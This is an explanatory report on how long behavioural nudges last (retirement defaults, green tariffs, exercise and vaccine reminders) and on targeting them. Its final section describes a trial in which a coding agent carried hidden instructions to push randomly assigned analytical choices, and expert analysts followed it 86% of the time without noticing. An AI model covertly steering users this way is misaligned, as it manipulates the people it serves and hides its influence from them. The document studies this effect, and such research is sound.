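A nudge's effect can last in two ways. The nudge can keep working for as long as it is used, as when a monthly reminder brings in as many deposits in its second year as in its first. The behavior can also continue after the nudge stops, as when someone keeps going to the gym after the reminders end. A trial that sends reminders throughout can measure only whether they keep working.

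The control group may also catch up. Suppose that 80 of 100 new employees save for retirement when their employer enrolls them automatically, while 40 of 100 in a control group save when they have to sign up. Three years later, the same 80 are still saving, but 70 of the control group now save too. The effect of the default has fallen from 40 percentage points to 10. Someone who tracked only the enrolled group would not see this decline.

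Finally, people may cancel out the gain with other choices. Someone who puts an extra $100 a month into a retirement account but also takes on an extra $100 a month in credit card debt is no richer, even if the extra contributions continue for decades.

Retirement saving is a good place to look for all four, because plan administrators keep records of the same accounts for years.

### Automatic enrollment after five years

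Many US employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account funded by paycheck deductions. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) summarizes 25 years of research on these plans. At several large employers, automatic enrollment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months on the job, but by only 31 to 34 points after 36 months. The effect shrank mainly because employees who weren't automatically enrolled gradually signed up on their own.

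*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined how much money people end up with, which participation doesn't show. It covered nine firms that changed their plans between 2003 and 2011. Four introduced automatic enrollment. Two already had it and added automatic increases, which raise an employee's contribution by 1% of pay each year unless the employee opts out. The other three introduced both at once. Each change applied only to new employees, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after a change with 55,937 hired in the year before it. This wasn't a randomized trial, but they adjusted for differences in age, sex, pay and length of employment.

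To compare someone who stayed for eight months with someone who stayed for eight years, the researchers converted each person's savings into an equivalent constant contribution rate:

c = 12 × b × (1.05^(1/12) − 1) / (1.05^(T/12) − 1)

Here b is the amount the employee keeps in the retirement system when they leave, as a fraction of annual pay, and T is the number of months in the job. The formula uses an assumed investment return of 5% a year. Someone who leaves after 24 months with 4% of a year's pay has a rate of 1.9%. If they cash out half of it, the rate falls to just under 1%.

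The first row of the table gives the estimate that earlier methods would produce. Each later row adds a correction, except the last, which tests an assumption. The figures are increases in the contribution rate, as a percentage of pay.

| Calculation | Automatic enrollment | Automatic increases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project from the first year, assuming 85% accept increases | – | 1.82 | 3.50 |
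| Use actual acceptance of the first increase | 2.20 | 0.82 | 3.12 |
| Use five years of contributions | 1.84 | 0.66 | 2.41 |
| Subtract employer money that leavers forfeit | 1.48 | 0.60 | 1.84 |
| Subtract cash withdrawals | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Same, but with Vanguard's acceptance rates | – | 0.87 | 1.11 |

Averaged across the nine firms, the full set of corrections lowers the estimated effect from 2.6% of pay to 0.6%, a reduction of 77%.

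The 85% in the first row comes from an earlier study by Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler. For all but one of the plans in that study, the data ended before the first increase was due, so the researchers could count only the people who had opted out in advance. Choi and colleagues could see what happened on the day the increase was due. In a larger set of 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Some of those who didn't accept were already contributing at or above the level where the increases stop. Among employees below that level, 54% accepted the first increase, 48% the second and 39% the third.

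Using five years of contributions lowers the estimates again, mostly because the control group, employees hired before the changes, also raised their contributions. At two of the firms that introduced automatic enrollment, these earlier hires raised their contributions faster than people hired after the change. At the firms with automatic increases, earlier hires raised their contributions almost as quickly without them. So most employees who accepted an automatic increase would probably have saved more anyway. Employees were also less passive than the usual account of defaults suggests. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrollment, about half of those still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

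The next correction is for employer contributions that employees lose when they leave. At many firms, employees can keep this money only if they stay for a certain time, often three years or more. Between 43% and 90% of new employees left within five years, depending on the firm, many of them too early to keep all of it.

Cash withdrawals make the biggest difference, lowering the nine-firm average by about 0.8 points. Employees who left a job cashed out 42% of their balances on average. At the time, an employer could close a former employee's account if it held under $1,000 and send them a check, unless they gave other instructions. Someone who earns $30,000 and saves 3% of it will have contributed $900 after a year. Employees hired under the automatic policies cashed out about 95% of the money in accounts under $1,000, but only 16% in accounts of $20,000 or more.

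At a given balance, the two groups cashed out at similar rates. The automatic policies lost more to withdrawals because they created many small accounts, and employers, also by default, paid out much of the money in them by check.

Choi and colleagues tested whether unusually low acceptance of the increases explains the result (last row of the table). At plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, 63% of employees accepted the first increase, 63% the second and 60% the third. The researchers recalculated the effects as if acceptance at the firms they studied had matched those levels, and assumed that none of the extra people would have saved more on their own. Even with this generous assumption, the effects were less than half of those in the first row.

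The 0.6% is a rough figure. The effect ranged from about 0.1% of pay at one firm to 1.4% at another, and these nine firms may not be typical. The method also assumes that people who change jobs will behave the same way under the same kind of plan at every later employer. But cashing out is common elsewhere too. Choi and colleagues cite one administrator's report, covering more than 2 million people, in which 40% of departing workers withdrew everything.

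A small effect in percentage points can also be sizable compared with what people would have saved anyway. At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrollment, the lasting gain equaled 19% of what the control group saved. For automatic increases alone, it was 4%.

### Who catches up

*Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) examined automatic enrollment in more than 100 American retirement plans. Savings were clearly higher after 12 months, but the average increase was modest after 36. Automatic enrollment also made savings significantly less unequal.

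In a 2019 draft, Choukhmane studied 34 firms that began automatically enrolling new employees in retirement plans at 3% of pay. Three years after joining, the median employee who had to sign up had contributed about as much in total as the median employee enrolled automatically. The same was true at the 75th percentile, but at the 25th percentile, employees enrolled automatically were still well ahead.

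People who start saving late can catch up fairly easily. Someone who saves nothing in the first year and 6% in the second has contributed as much as someone who saved 3% in both. If the employer matches contributions up to 6%, both also receive about the same match. Putting off the decision therefore costs less than it appears to after one year. Choukhmane's model of lifetime saving can reproduce what employees did if changing the contribution rate feels to them like a cost of about $250. Earlier estimates, which left out the chance to catch up, were in the thousands of dollars.

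Requiring people to choose can also work mainly by making them decide sooner. Beshears and colleagues describe a company that stopped requiring new employees to choose a contribution rate and instead let them sign up when they wished. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher under the requirement, and employees without it took two and a half years to reach the same level. The reserved vaccine appointments for health staff likewise changed when people acted but not how many did.

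If an assistant only gets users to do sooner what they would have done anyway, the difference in total actions between them and a comparison group will shrink as the months pass. Acting sooner can still matter, for example if an earlier vaccination prevents an illness the user would have caught while putting it off.

### How people undo a gain

Automatic enrollment in a pension at one job can reduce saving at the next. Britain required employers to start enrolling workers automatically between 2012 and 2017, beginning with the largest. In the online appendix to the published paper, Choukhmane compared people who joined the same employer in the same year, before that employer enrolled workers automatically. Those whose previous employer had been subject to the requirement were 12.8 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's plan, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 24 points.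 Their participation was not lower when the new employer also enrolled people automatically.

This is evidence against the idea that automatic enrollment teaches people to save. They may have saved less because they already had some savings and felt less need to add to them, or because they expected their new employer to enroll them soon and waited. The drop was larger where the new employer was due to start automatic enrollment within a year, which is consistent with waiting, but that difference could be chance. If waiting does explain part of the drop, it resembles the reliance on reminders described earlier.

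Automatic enrollment in a pension can also lead people to borrow more. Beshears and colleagues studied British employers with fewer than 30 workers, which the government had randomly assigned different dates to start automatic enrollment. Each month of enrollment raised pension contributions by £32 to £38 and unsecured debt, such as credit card balances, by £7, so the new debt offset 18% to 22% of the extra saving. Workers also became slightly more likely to have a mortgage, which adds a debt but also a home, and they defaulted on fewer loans. An earlier study of civilian employees of the US Army found no significant increase in most kinds of debt, but its sample was too small to rule out an offset of this size.

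Choi and colleagues cite similar results for credit cards. In one study, reminders to make card payments led to more overdraft fees on checking accounts. In another, researchers made it harder to see the option of automatically paying only the minimum each month. Card debt did not fall, because people adjusted their payments in other ways. By contrast, a text message encouraging people to save raised saving among some recipients without raising their borrowing.

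A trial that measures only the behavior the assistant targets would miss all of these offsets. An offset that erases the effect isn't necessarily bad for the person, since someone who cashes out a retirement account between jobs may need the money for rent.

### Green electricity

Some defaults have much longer-lasting effects. Two Swiss electricity suppliers moved their existing customers to renewable power, at a slightly higher price, unless the customers opted out. In *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021) analyzed the records of more than 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses. About 80% of customers stayed with the green default, and the effect was largely stable for at least four years.

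The University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* gives figures for two suppliers. At one, the share of households on the conventional tariff fell from 97% to 15% after green energy became the default, and 80% were still on the green tariff in year six. Among small and medium-sized businesses, the conventional share fell from 97% to 23%, and 71% were on the green tariff in year six. At the other supplier, the share of households on the conventional tariff fell from 98.8% to 11%.

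The study had no control group, so something else could have caused the change, but few events would move more than 80% of a company's customers to a more expensive product. A control group also seems unlikely to have caught up, since only about 3% of households had left the conventional tariff before the change. Many American employees meant to join their retirement plan eventually, so the default made less difference over time, whereas few Swiss households seem likely to have switched to a green tariff on their own.

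Nor did customers undo the gain by using more electricity because it was clean. Six years of consumption data showed no sign of this.

People may keep a tariff or other default setting for years without ever looking at it, so keeping it doesn't mean that they would have picked it. In *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2020) compared the contracts that Swiss electricity customers had under a default with the choices the same people made in a survey with no default. They concluded that the default reduced greenhouse gas emissions but led poorer households to pay more.

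### After a program ends

The Swiss electricity default never stopped, so its results can't show what happens when a nudge ends, but a large study of exercise can. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of four-week programs to get gym members to exercise more. Many of the programs paid small rewards, so they weren't purely nudges. The researchers tracked gym visits for another ten weeks after the programs ended, as the newspaper Ventura Breeze reported in *Physical activity*.

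During the four weeks, 24 of the 53 programs (45%) significantly increased gym visits, by 9% to 27%. In *Megastudy scepticism*, Collins reports that the control group averaged 1.48 visits a week and that the successful programs added 0.14 to 0.40 visits a week. That is about half a visit to one and a half visits over the whole program. The most effective program gave people a small reward for coming back after they had missed a workout.

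Only about four of the 53 programs (8%) had a measurable effect after they ended, and some of those results may be due to chance. If none of the 53 had a lasting effect, two or three would still be expected to pass the usual significance test, in one direction or the other.

Some of the 92% of programs with no detectable lasting effect may still have had one. A program that added 0.2 visits a week and kept half of that effect would add 0.1 afterward, which is harder to detect with the same number of people. When the researchers pooled all the successful programs, they found that some of the extra exercise continued, in about the same proportion as in earlier research. Pooling gives a better estimate of persistence than counting the programs that pass a statistical test.

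In the Afghan savings trial, the default's effect on saving was 40 percentage points early on and 10 points after the default ended, so about a quarter of the effect remained. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure slightly different things, but a quarter is a substantial share for a default assigned by lottery.

### Why some effects last

The search engine experiment directly tested one reason by requiring some people to choose again. The other reasons below are less certain because they come from comparing studies that differ in many ways.

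An effect is more likely to last if it depends on one decision rather than many. A household that accepts a green tariff doesn't have to accept it again for each kilowatt-hour, but a gym member has to decide again for every workout. Suppose 5% of the people still doing what a nudge encouraged give it up each time they face the decision again. If they face it once a year, 81% will still be doing it after four years, but if they face it once a week, only 7% will be left after one year.

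Reminders can have lasting effects when the action they prompt is lasting. A person who gets a booster because of a text message stays vaccinated, although they will need another text for next year's booster. A reminder can also lead someone to replace many decisions with one. The city emails about automatic bill payment did this, because someone who has set up the payments no longer has to remember each bill.

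A default has less effect if people later have to make an active choice. In the search experiment, Bing ended up with 40% of searches when nobody asked people to choose again, and 22% when they had to.

The effect of automatic increases in retirement saving may have weakened for a similar reason. Each increase visibly reduces take-home pay, which gives the employee a reason to reconsider. Choi and colleagues suggest that the increases were more noticeable at the firms they studied than at those in Vanguard's data, where acceptance hardly fell from one year to the next. But people don't always reject a change they notice. When Britain raised its minimum default pension contribution from 2% of pay to 5% and then 8%, opt-outs didn't rise significantly, though workers who opted out would also have given up a growing contribution from their employer.

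These results matter for an assistant because it controls how often users are prompted to reconsider a choice. If it picks the same airline for every trip and asks only "Shall I book it?", the user approves a new purchase each time but may never reconsider the airline. The choice of airline is then more like an electricity tariff, which stays in place until the customer changes it, than a series of separate choices. An assistant that listed the alternatives once a year would probably have less lasting influence.

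Habit seems to explain only some of the lasting effects. Some gym visits continued after the programs ended, and over half of the people who chose to keep Bing said they had gotten used to it. But British workers who had been saving automatically were less likely to join their next plan, although a saving habit would have made them more likely to join. The difference may be that people go to the gym or use a search engine repeatedly, while workers whose employers deduct pension contributions only have to leave a setting alone. That gives them little practice for a job where saving requires a form.

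Repeating a nudge can also weaken its effect, as early signs from the Bolivian savings reminders suggest. When an assistant sends a prompt every day, the effect after a year will depend heavily on whether people make the action a habit or get used to the message and start ignoring it.

A change in a person's surroundings can end an otherwise stable effect. Most households stay at the same address for a long time (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2017, *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults*), so their electricity contract rarely comes up for renewal. New employees change jobs much more often. In Vanguard plans with an automatic savings feature, 29% leave within a year and 52% within three years. Each job change can cost them employer contributions, prompt them to cash out their savings, and restart their automatic increases at the lowest savings rate.

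Choi and colleagues call job changes a key weakness in the American retirement system. One of their proposals is to let workers carry their contribution rate from one job to the next. An assistant could do the same for almost any default by keeping a user's settings when they change jobs, homes or phones. Its defaults might then last longer than those in the retirement studies, where a new employer usually meant starting again.

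## Who responds, and what targeting can add

Automatic enrollment had a more lasting effect on some employees' savings than on others', and such differences can't be seen in an average. An assistant that could tell who responds to which nudge might therefore have more influence than the averages suggest.

### What an average can hide

When the outcome is a yes-or-no action, there are four types of people. Some would act with or without the nudge, and some wouldn't act either way. Others act only if they get the nudge, and a few may act only if they don't, perhaps because the nudge annoys them. The trial result depends on the last two types:

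average effect = share who act only with the nudge − share who act only without it

The average government nudge raised the share of people who acted from 17.3% to 18.7%. We can't tell from those two percentages how many people the nudge affected. The simplest explanation is that it got 1.4% of people to act and put nobody off. At the other extreme, the 18.7% who acted with the nudge could be entirely different people from the 17.3% who would have acted without it, in which case the nudge changed what 36% of people did. Nobody would expect anything so extreme, but it is possible.

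A two-group trial can't show whether a nudge changed what a particular person did, because each person either gets the nudge or doesn't. Someone who pays a bill after a reminder might have paid it anyway. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) therefore estimates average effects for people with similar characteristics, such as students of about the same age with similar grades. This shows how effects differ between groups, but people within each group may still respond differently.

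Comparing groups also takes far more data than finding an overall average. In the earlier example, a trial with 10,006 people in each arm, the standard error of the effect was about 0.6 points. Among a quarter of those people, it doubles to about 1.2 points. The effects in two such quarters would have to differ by about 3.5 points to be statistically significant, which is more than twice the average effect of a government nudge. Researchers who compare many groups will also find some differences by chance.

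### Defaults and knowledge

Defaults seem to have the largest effect on people who know least about the decision. In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) asked 825 people to make five financial decisions, such as which credit card to get if they always paid only the minimum. In each decision, one option would save the most money. The researchers randomly preselected that option, a worse one or none.

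People chose the best answer 78% of the time when it was the default, 71% when there was no default and 62% when a worse answer was the default. The defaults affected people in the bottom half for socioeconomic status (a combination of education, occupation and income) over 2.2 times as much as people in the top half. If that ratio applies to percentage points, the 16-point gap between good and bad defaults was about 22 points for the bottom half and 10 for the top half.

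Knowledge explains most of this difference. Defaults had more effect on people who had low financial literacy or trouble with percentages and probabilities. Once Mrkva and colleagues accounted for both, socioeconomic status made almost no further difference. According to the American Marketing Association's *Two Novel Ways to Reduce Socioeconomic Disparities* (2021), later experiments suggested that greater uncertainty and anxiety about the decision partly explain why defaults have more effect on people with less knowledge.

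People with less knowledge were also more likely to keep the default when there was no right answer, as in a choice between painkillers. So the pattern isn't just due to better-informed people spotting mistakes.

The decisions were hypothetical, and the sample overrepresented people with very little or very advanced education. However, Mrkva and colleagues report the same pattern in real retirement decisions, and Choukhmane's finding that automatic enrollment made savings less unequal is consistent with it.

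Defaults can therefore narrow or widen the gap between better- and worse-informed people, depending on whether the defaults are good or bad. An assistant that preselected an overpriced insurance policy would probably do the most harm to the users least able to notice the high price. An evaluation that reported only the average effect would understate the assistant's influence on those users.

Users are unlikely to report this influence. Participants expected to answer correctly 65% of the time with a good default and 64% with a bad one, but they actually did so 78% and 62% of the time. The participants most affected by defaults did not expect a larger effect than anyone else did.

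### Reminders and prior intention

Reminders follow a different pattern because they work only on people who already want to act, at least a little. *Scaling Nudges* used the share of the control group who acted as a rough measure of motivation in 123 trials of reminders and other nudges. Effects grew as that share rose to about 30%, then leveled off and began to shrink. When hardly anyone acts without a nudge, most people probably don't want to act, and when nearly everyone already acts, few people are left to influence.

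Trials differ in many ways besides motivation, so comparisons within a single trial are better evidence. *Scaling Nudges* also reanalyzed the 2021 trials of COVID vaccine texts at UCLA Health, using data from everyone enrolled up to mid-April. Patients joined in batches as they became eligible. The texts had larger effects in batches where more of the patients who weren't sent a text got vaccinated.

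Chance variation can't easily explain this. If a batch's control group happened to have an unusually high vaccination rate, the measured effect in that batch would be too small, which would produce the opposite pattern.

The texts also worked better on patients who had gotten a flu shot in either of the previous two seasons. Patients in Republican-leaning counties, where people were on average less willing to get a COVID vaccine, responded little or not at all. In a follow-up trial, patients who still hadn't booked or gotten a shot received a text about eight days after their first invitation. The text raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 2.8 in the first trial.

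A low rate of action can therefore be a reason to use a default but a reason not to use a reminder. Someone who hasn't joined a pension plan because they find it confusing is a good candidate for a default, but a reminder is poorly suited to someone who hasn't gotten a vaccine because they don't want one.

### Moving an action instead of causing it

Some people who seem to respond to a nudge would have acted anyway, but later or somewhere else. Economists call this substitution. The researchers in the UCLA Health trials could measure it because they had both the health system's records and California's immunization registry. The table shows the effect of the text message in the first trial, which covered 187,134 patients.

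| Outcome | Without a text | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated at UCLA Health within four weeks | 10.6% | 2.8 |
| Vaccinated at UCLA Health within eight weeks | 13.4% | 2.8 |
| Vaccinated anywhere in California within four weeks | 30.2% | 1.0 |
| Vaccinated anywhere in California within eight weeks | 38.8% | 0.5 |

UCLA Health's own records show a lasting gain of 2.8 points, but nearly two-thirds of the gain at four weeks came from people who would otherwise have gone to another provider in that time. After eight weeks, the statewide gain had fallen to 0.5 points, which could be chance. So perhaps 5 of every 28 extra vaccinations at UCLA Health were for people who would otherwise have remained unvaccinated, though the texts also got some people vaccinated sooner.

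The same problem affects the wider literature. Across the 123 trials, effects averaged about 4 points larger when people could have done the same thing in ways the researchers didn't measure, and about 7 points larger when researchers stopped measuring within a week. Academic trials used such narrow measures more often than government trials, and their control groups were more likely to act. Adjusting for both differences reduced the gap in average effects between academic and government trials from 5.7 points to 3.0. Some of the gap that DellaVigna and Linos attributed to publication bias may therefore have come from differences in whom the trials studied and what they measured.

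Substitution can also distort what an assistant learns about whom to nudge. If it counts only purchases through its own checkout, it will learn to target people who were about to buy the same thing elsewhere. Its influence will seem to grow when it is mostly getting better at finding customers who are easy to divert. The diversion is still real influence from the perspective of the shop that gets the sale.

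### The gain from perfect targeting

Suppose a nudge changes each person's chance of acting by some number of percentage points, and that these individual effects follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. An assistant that knew everyone's effect could nudge only the people it would make more likely to act. The average gain across all users, including those it left alone, would be:

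m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)

Φ(m/s) is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of m/s, which here equals the share of people with a positive effect. φ(m/s) is the height of the curve at that point. If the people the assistant nudged had an average effect of m, the gain would be m·Φ(m/s). Their average effect is higher than m, which adds s·φ(m/s) to the gain.

With a mean of 1.4 points and a standard deviation of 3, m/s is 0.47. About 68% of people have a positive effect, and the height of the curve is 0.358:

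1.4 × 0.68 + 3 × 0.358 ≈ 2.0 percentage points

Perfect targeting would therefore raise the average gain from 1.4 points to about 2.0. The mean comes from the government trials, but the standard deviation of 3 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Standard deviation of individual effects | Share of people with a positive effect | Gain from perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 92% | 1.4 points |
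| 3 points | 68% | 2.0 points |
| 6 points | 59% | 3.2 points |
| 10 points | 56% | 4.7 points |

Targeting increases the total effect only by leaving out people who would become less likely to act if reminded. If there are no such people, the assistant gets the largest total effect by reminding everyone, and targeting only reduces the number of messages it sends. That still has some value, since unnecessary messages lead people to unsubscribe.

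In practice, an assistant has to predict the effect on each person. If its predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects, and both follow bell curves, the formula still works with r·s in place of s. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the gain from 2.0 points to 1.54, so targeting adds less than a quarter of what it would with perfect predictions.

Even a correlation of 0.5 would take a lot of data. Suppose an assistant decides at random each day whether to remind a user about a daily task that they do about half the time. After a year, its estimate of the reminder's effect on that user has a standard error of about 5 points, larger than the assumed spread of 3 points between people. If it combines that estimate with the average for all users, its predictions will have a correlation of about 0.5 with the true effects. For a task that comes up once a year, it can learn almost nothing from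 the user's own responses and has to rely on data from similar people.

An assistant can also choose between different nudges for each person, which may help even if none of them backfires. Suppose two messages each have an average effect of 1.4 points, with a spread of 3 across people. If people's responses to the two messages are uncorrelated, sending each person the better one would give an average gain of 3.1 points. If the correlation is 0.8, which seems more plausible for two reminders about the same task, the average gain is about 2.2 points. Both figures assume the assistant knows exactly how each person would respond to each message.

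### Targeting reminders about student aid

Athey and colleagues tested targeting with data from over 53,000 community college students in New York. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, some students got only the college's usual emails, while others also got a series of texts and emails about renewing. In 2017, the extra messages raised the share who renewed by the June deadline from 37% to 43%, an increase of 6.4 percentage points. In 2018, the increase was 12.1 points.

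The researchers used a causal forest, a machine-learning method, to estimate how the effect varied with characteristics such as age, grades and credits earned. The method repeatedly splits students into groups for which the effect differs as much as possible, then averages over thousands of such splits. The researchers tested its predictions on students whose data it had not used.

The messages' effects varied between students. Students with above-median predicted effects gained about three to five points more than the rest, and students who had dropped out by the time the messages began gained less. But the individual estimates exaggerated the differences between students. The researchers found no sign that the messages discouraged anyone from renewing.

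They then asked how much of the 2017 gain the college could have kept by messaging only half of the students.

| How the college picks half of the students | Share of the full gain it keeps |
|---|---|
| At random | 50% |
| Least likely to renew without messages | under 33% |
| Highest effect predicted by the causal forest | about 68% |
| Highest effect predicted from chance of renewing | about 75% |

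Picking the students who seemed to need the most help worked worse than picking at random, probably because most of them were too unlikely to renew for a text to change the outcome. The best method used a simple model in which a message multiplies every student's odds of renewing by the same amount. A message that raises a 50% chance to 56% would then raise a 5% chance only to about 6%, and a 90% chance to 92%. The method therefore gives priority to students whose chances of renewing are closer to 50%.

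The simple model probably did better than the causal forest because it only had to predict who would renew, which researchers can do using ordinary records. The causal forest had to estimate the effect of a message, which is hard even with thousands of students.

The 75% implies an effect of about 10 points on the targeted half and 3 points on the others. The difference is large, but messaging everyone still produced the most renewals. Targeting would help the college if it could send only half the messages or had something better to offer the less responsive half.

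### Google's trial of Fitbit notifications

Targeting can also mean sending everyone a message but choosing its content and timing for each person. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes PEARL, a trial in which Google tested this approach. In 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. A control group got no extra notifications. The other three groups got one a day, in the morning or afternoon, from the same library of about 155 messages.

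For the random group, a program picked the type of message and the time at random each day, as in a micro-randomized trial. The fixed group got more messages about the barriers to exercise they had reported in an initial survey, usually at the time of day they preferred. For the last group, the program used reinforcement learning, trying different messages and learning from the results. It predicted which message and time would most increase a person's steps over the next 24 hours, using details such as their age, weight and recent activity. The researchers retrained it every week on data from everyone in the group.

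The table shows differences in the change in average daily steps since the month before the trial, when participants averaged 5,618.

| Comparison | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning vs. control | +296 | +210 |
| Random vs. control | +78 | +63 |
| Fixed vs. control | +58 | +75 |
| Reinforcement learning vs. random | +218 | +147 |
| Reinforcement learning vs. fixed | +238 | +135 |

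Notifications chosen by reinforcement learning added about 5% to daily steps in the first month and 4% in the second. Random and fixed notifications had no detectable effect, though given the margin of error, random ones could have added up to about 230 steps in the first month. Tailoring messages to people's survey answers worked no better than choosing them at random. Some of those messages assumed people had sidewalks or stairs nearby, and users' comments suggested this was often wrong.

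None of the four main comparisons for month two was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons, with P values from 0.19 to 0.88. The researchers had chosen these comparisons before the analysis: random with control, fixed with random, and reinforcement learning with each of random and fixed. The 210-step gain over the control group wasn't one of the four, so its unadjusted P value of 0.01 is weaker evidence of a second-month effect than it looks. The month-one results were secondary outcomes and were also unadjusted.

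Missing participants could also bias the comparison with the control group. The analysis covered 7,711 participants, or 57% of those randomized. It excluded people who turned out to have averaged 8,000 or more steps a day beforehand, which shouldn't bias the comparison. But it also excluded people who withdrew or who had fewer than seven days with at least 500 steps in any month, and the notifications could have affected who met those criteria. In the control group, 13.5% withdrew, compared with about 10.6% of the others. The final analysis kept 55% of the control group and 59% of the reinforcement-learning group. If the activity of people who left changed differently from that of people who stayed, the 296 and 210 could be too high or too low.

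Comparisons between the groups that got notifications are more trustworthy because everyone in them got a daily message. The best evidence for adaptive selection is therefore its 218-step advantage over random messages in month one (95% interval roughly 64 to 372). In month two, the interval was about −15 to 309, which includes zero.

Even that advantage may not come from personalization. The program sent more messages about people's ability to exercise, and more in the afternoon, than random selection did, so it may have learned mainly which messages worked best on average. To test whether personalization helped, a trial would need another group that got those messages without individual tailoring.

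### Whether personalized nudges wear off

The gain over the control group fell from 296 steps to 210, but PEARL doesn't establish that the effect was fading, because a model of day-by-day results showed no detectable decline relative to the control group. Lee and colleagues suggest that any decline may reflect the program's objective. It was set up to maximize steps in the next 24 hours, regardless of whether a message would keep someone walking a month later.

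*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more personal nudge. The researchers used AI to put each participant's face on a video of a fitter person exercising, so that people saw an ideal version of themselves. In a one-week trial with 28 people, the videos improved exercise performance, but motivational messages in an AI copy of the participant's voice had no significant effect.

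A four-week trial of the videos with 31 people followed. The video group performed better than the control group throughout, but it improved more slowly after two weeks. In interviews, participants said they got used to the videos but also adopted the goal shown in them. An evaluation that looked only at weekly improvement could confuse an early boost that people keep with one that disappears. The trial was too small to show how long the advantage would last or how large it would be in a wider population.

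Messages that people like are easier to make than messages that change what they do. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of choosing and writing daily exercise messages over 30 days, with 54 active participants. Participants gave much higher ratings to messages personalized by a language model than to standard ones. But changes in their motivation to exercise were small and too uncertain to interpret, and the main outcomes did not include how much they exercised.

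In PEARL's final survey, 37% of respondents in the reinforcement-learning group rated the notifications' relevance and customization favorably, compared with 27% in the random group. The control group received no notifications, but 11% of its respondents also rated them favorably.

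## What experiments with AI assistants have found

Many AI assistants can now hold a conversation and do some of a user's work, which the program that chose Google's Fitbit notifications couldn't. They can therefore argue for an option and also build it into what they produce. Most experiments with such assistants last an hour or less, and the measured effects are much larger than those of a reminder letter or text message.

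### A coding agent with a coin-flip preference

Herdagdelen and colleagues recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a program or treatment changes. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyze data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized an advisory service that farms could choose to join, and the analysts had to recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

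The analysts faced five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms to cover | All members | Enrolled farms only |
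| Weight of each farm | By production | Equal |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

Difference-in-differences compares how much productivity changed at farms that joined with how much it changed at farms that didn't. The alternative compares the farms' productivity levels after adjusting for other differences between them.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its position if the data clearly went against it. No analyst guessed that the preferences were assigned, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial.

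On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, which gives the 72-point contrast calculated earlier. Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, though a trial with 50 people could detect only large differences.

The agent gave its opinion first on 77% of decisions, and many analysts probably hadn't formed their own by then. But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

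Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This doesn't prove that the arguments convinced them, because someone justifying a defensible choice may use the best argument they have heard, and people don't usually say where they got their reasons. Even so, an employer who read these explanations would learn very little about how much the agent had influenced the analysis.

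The analysts also had good reason to rely on the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI.

### Default or persuasion

The 72 points reflect the combined effect of a default and persuasion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the important decisions. If the expert doesn't make one of those decisions, the agent's preferred method goes into the code and stays there as a default. But the agent also argued for its method and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other one.

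KIberblick reports that the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of decisions, where a default could have had the most influence. Even if they followed the agent on all of these, they must also have followed it on 47 of the other 61 to reach the total of 86 out of 100. That is well above the half expected by chance, so passive acceptance can't explain the whole effect.

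The default may explain much less than 39%, because an analyst who said nothing could still have found the agent's argument convincing. To separate the effect of the default from that of the argument, an experiment would need one group whose agent silently used its preferred method and another whose agent argued for a method but waited for the analyst to choose.

### From small decisions to the recommendation

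The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), which could be due to chance. Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend something that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points (p = 0.110). Each analyst made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial had far less data on recommendations and could have missed a sizable effect.

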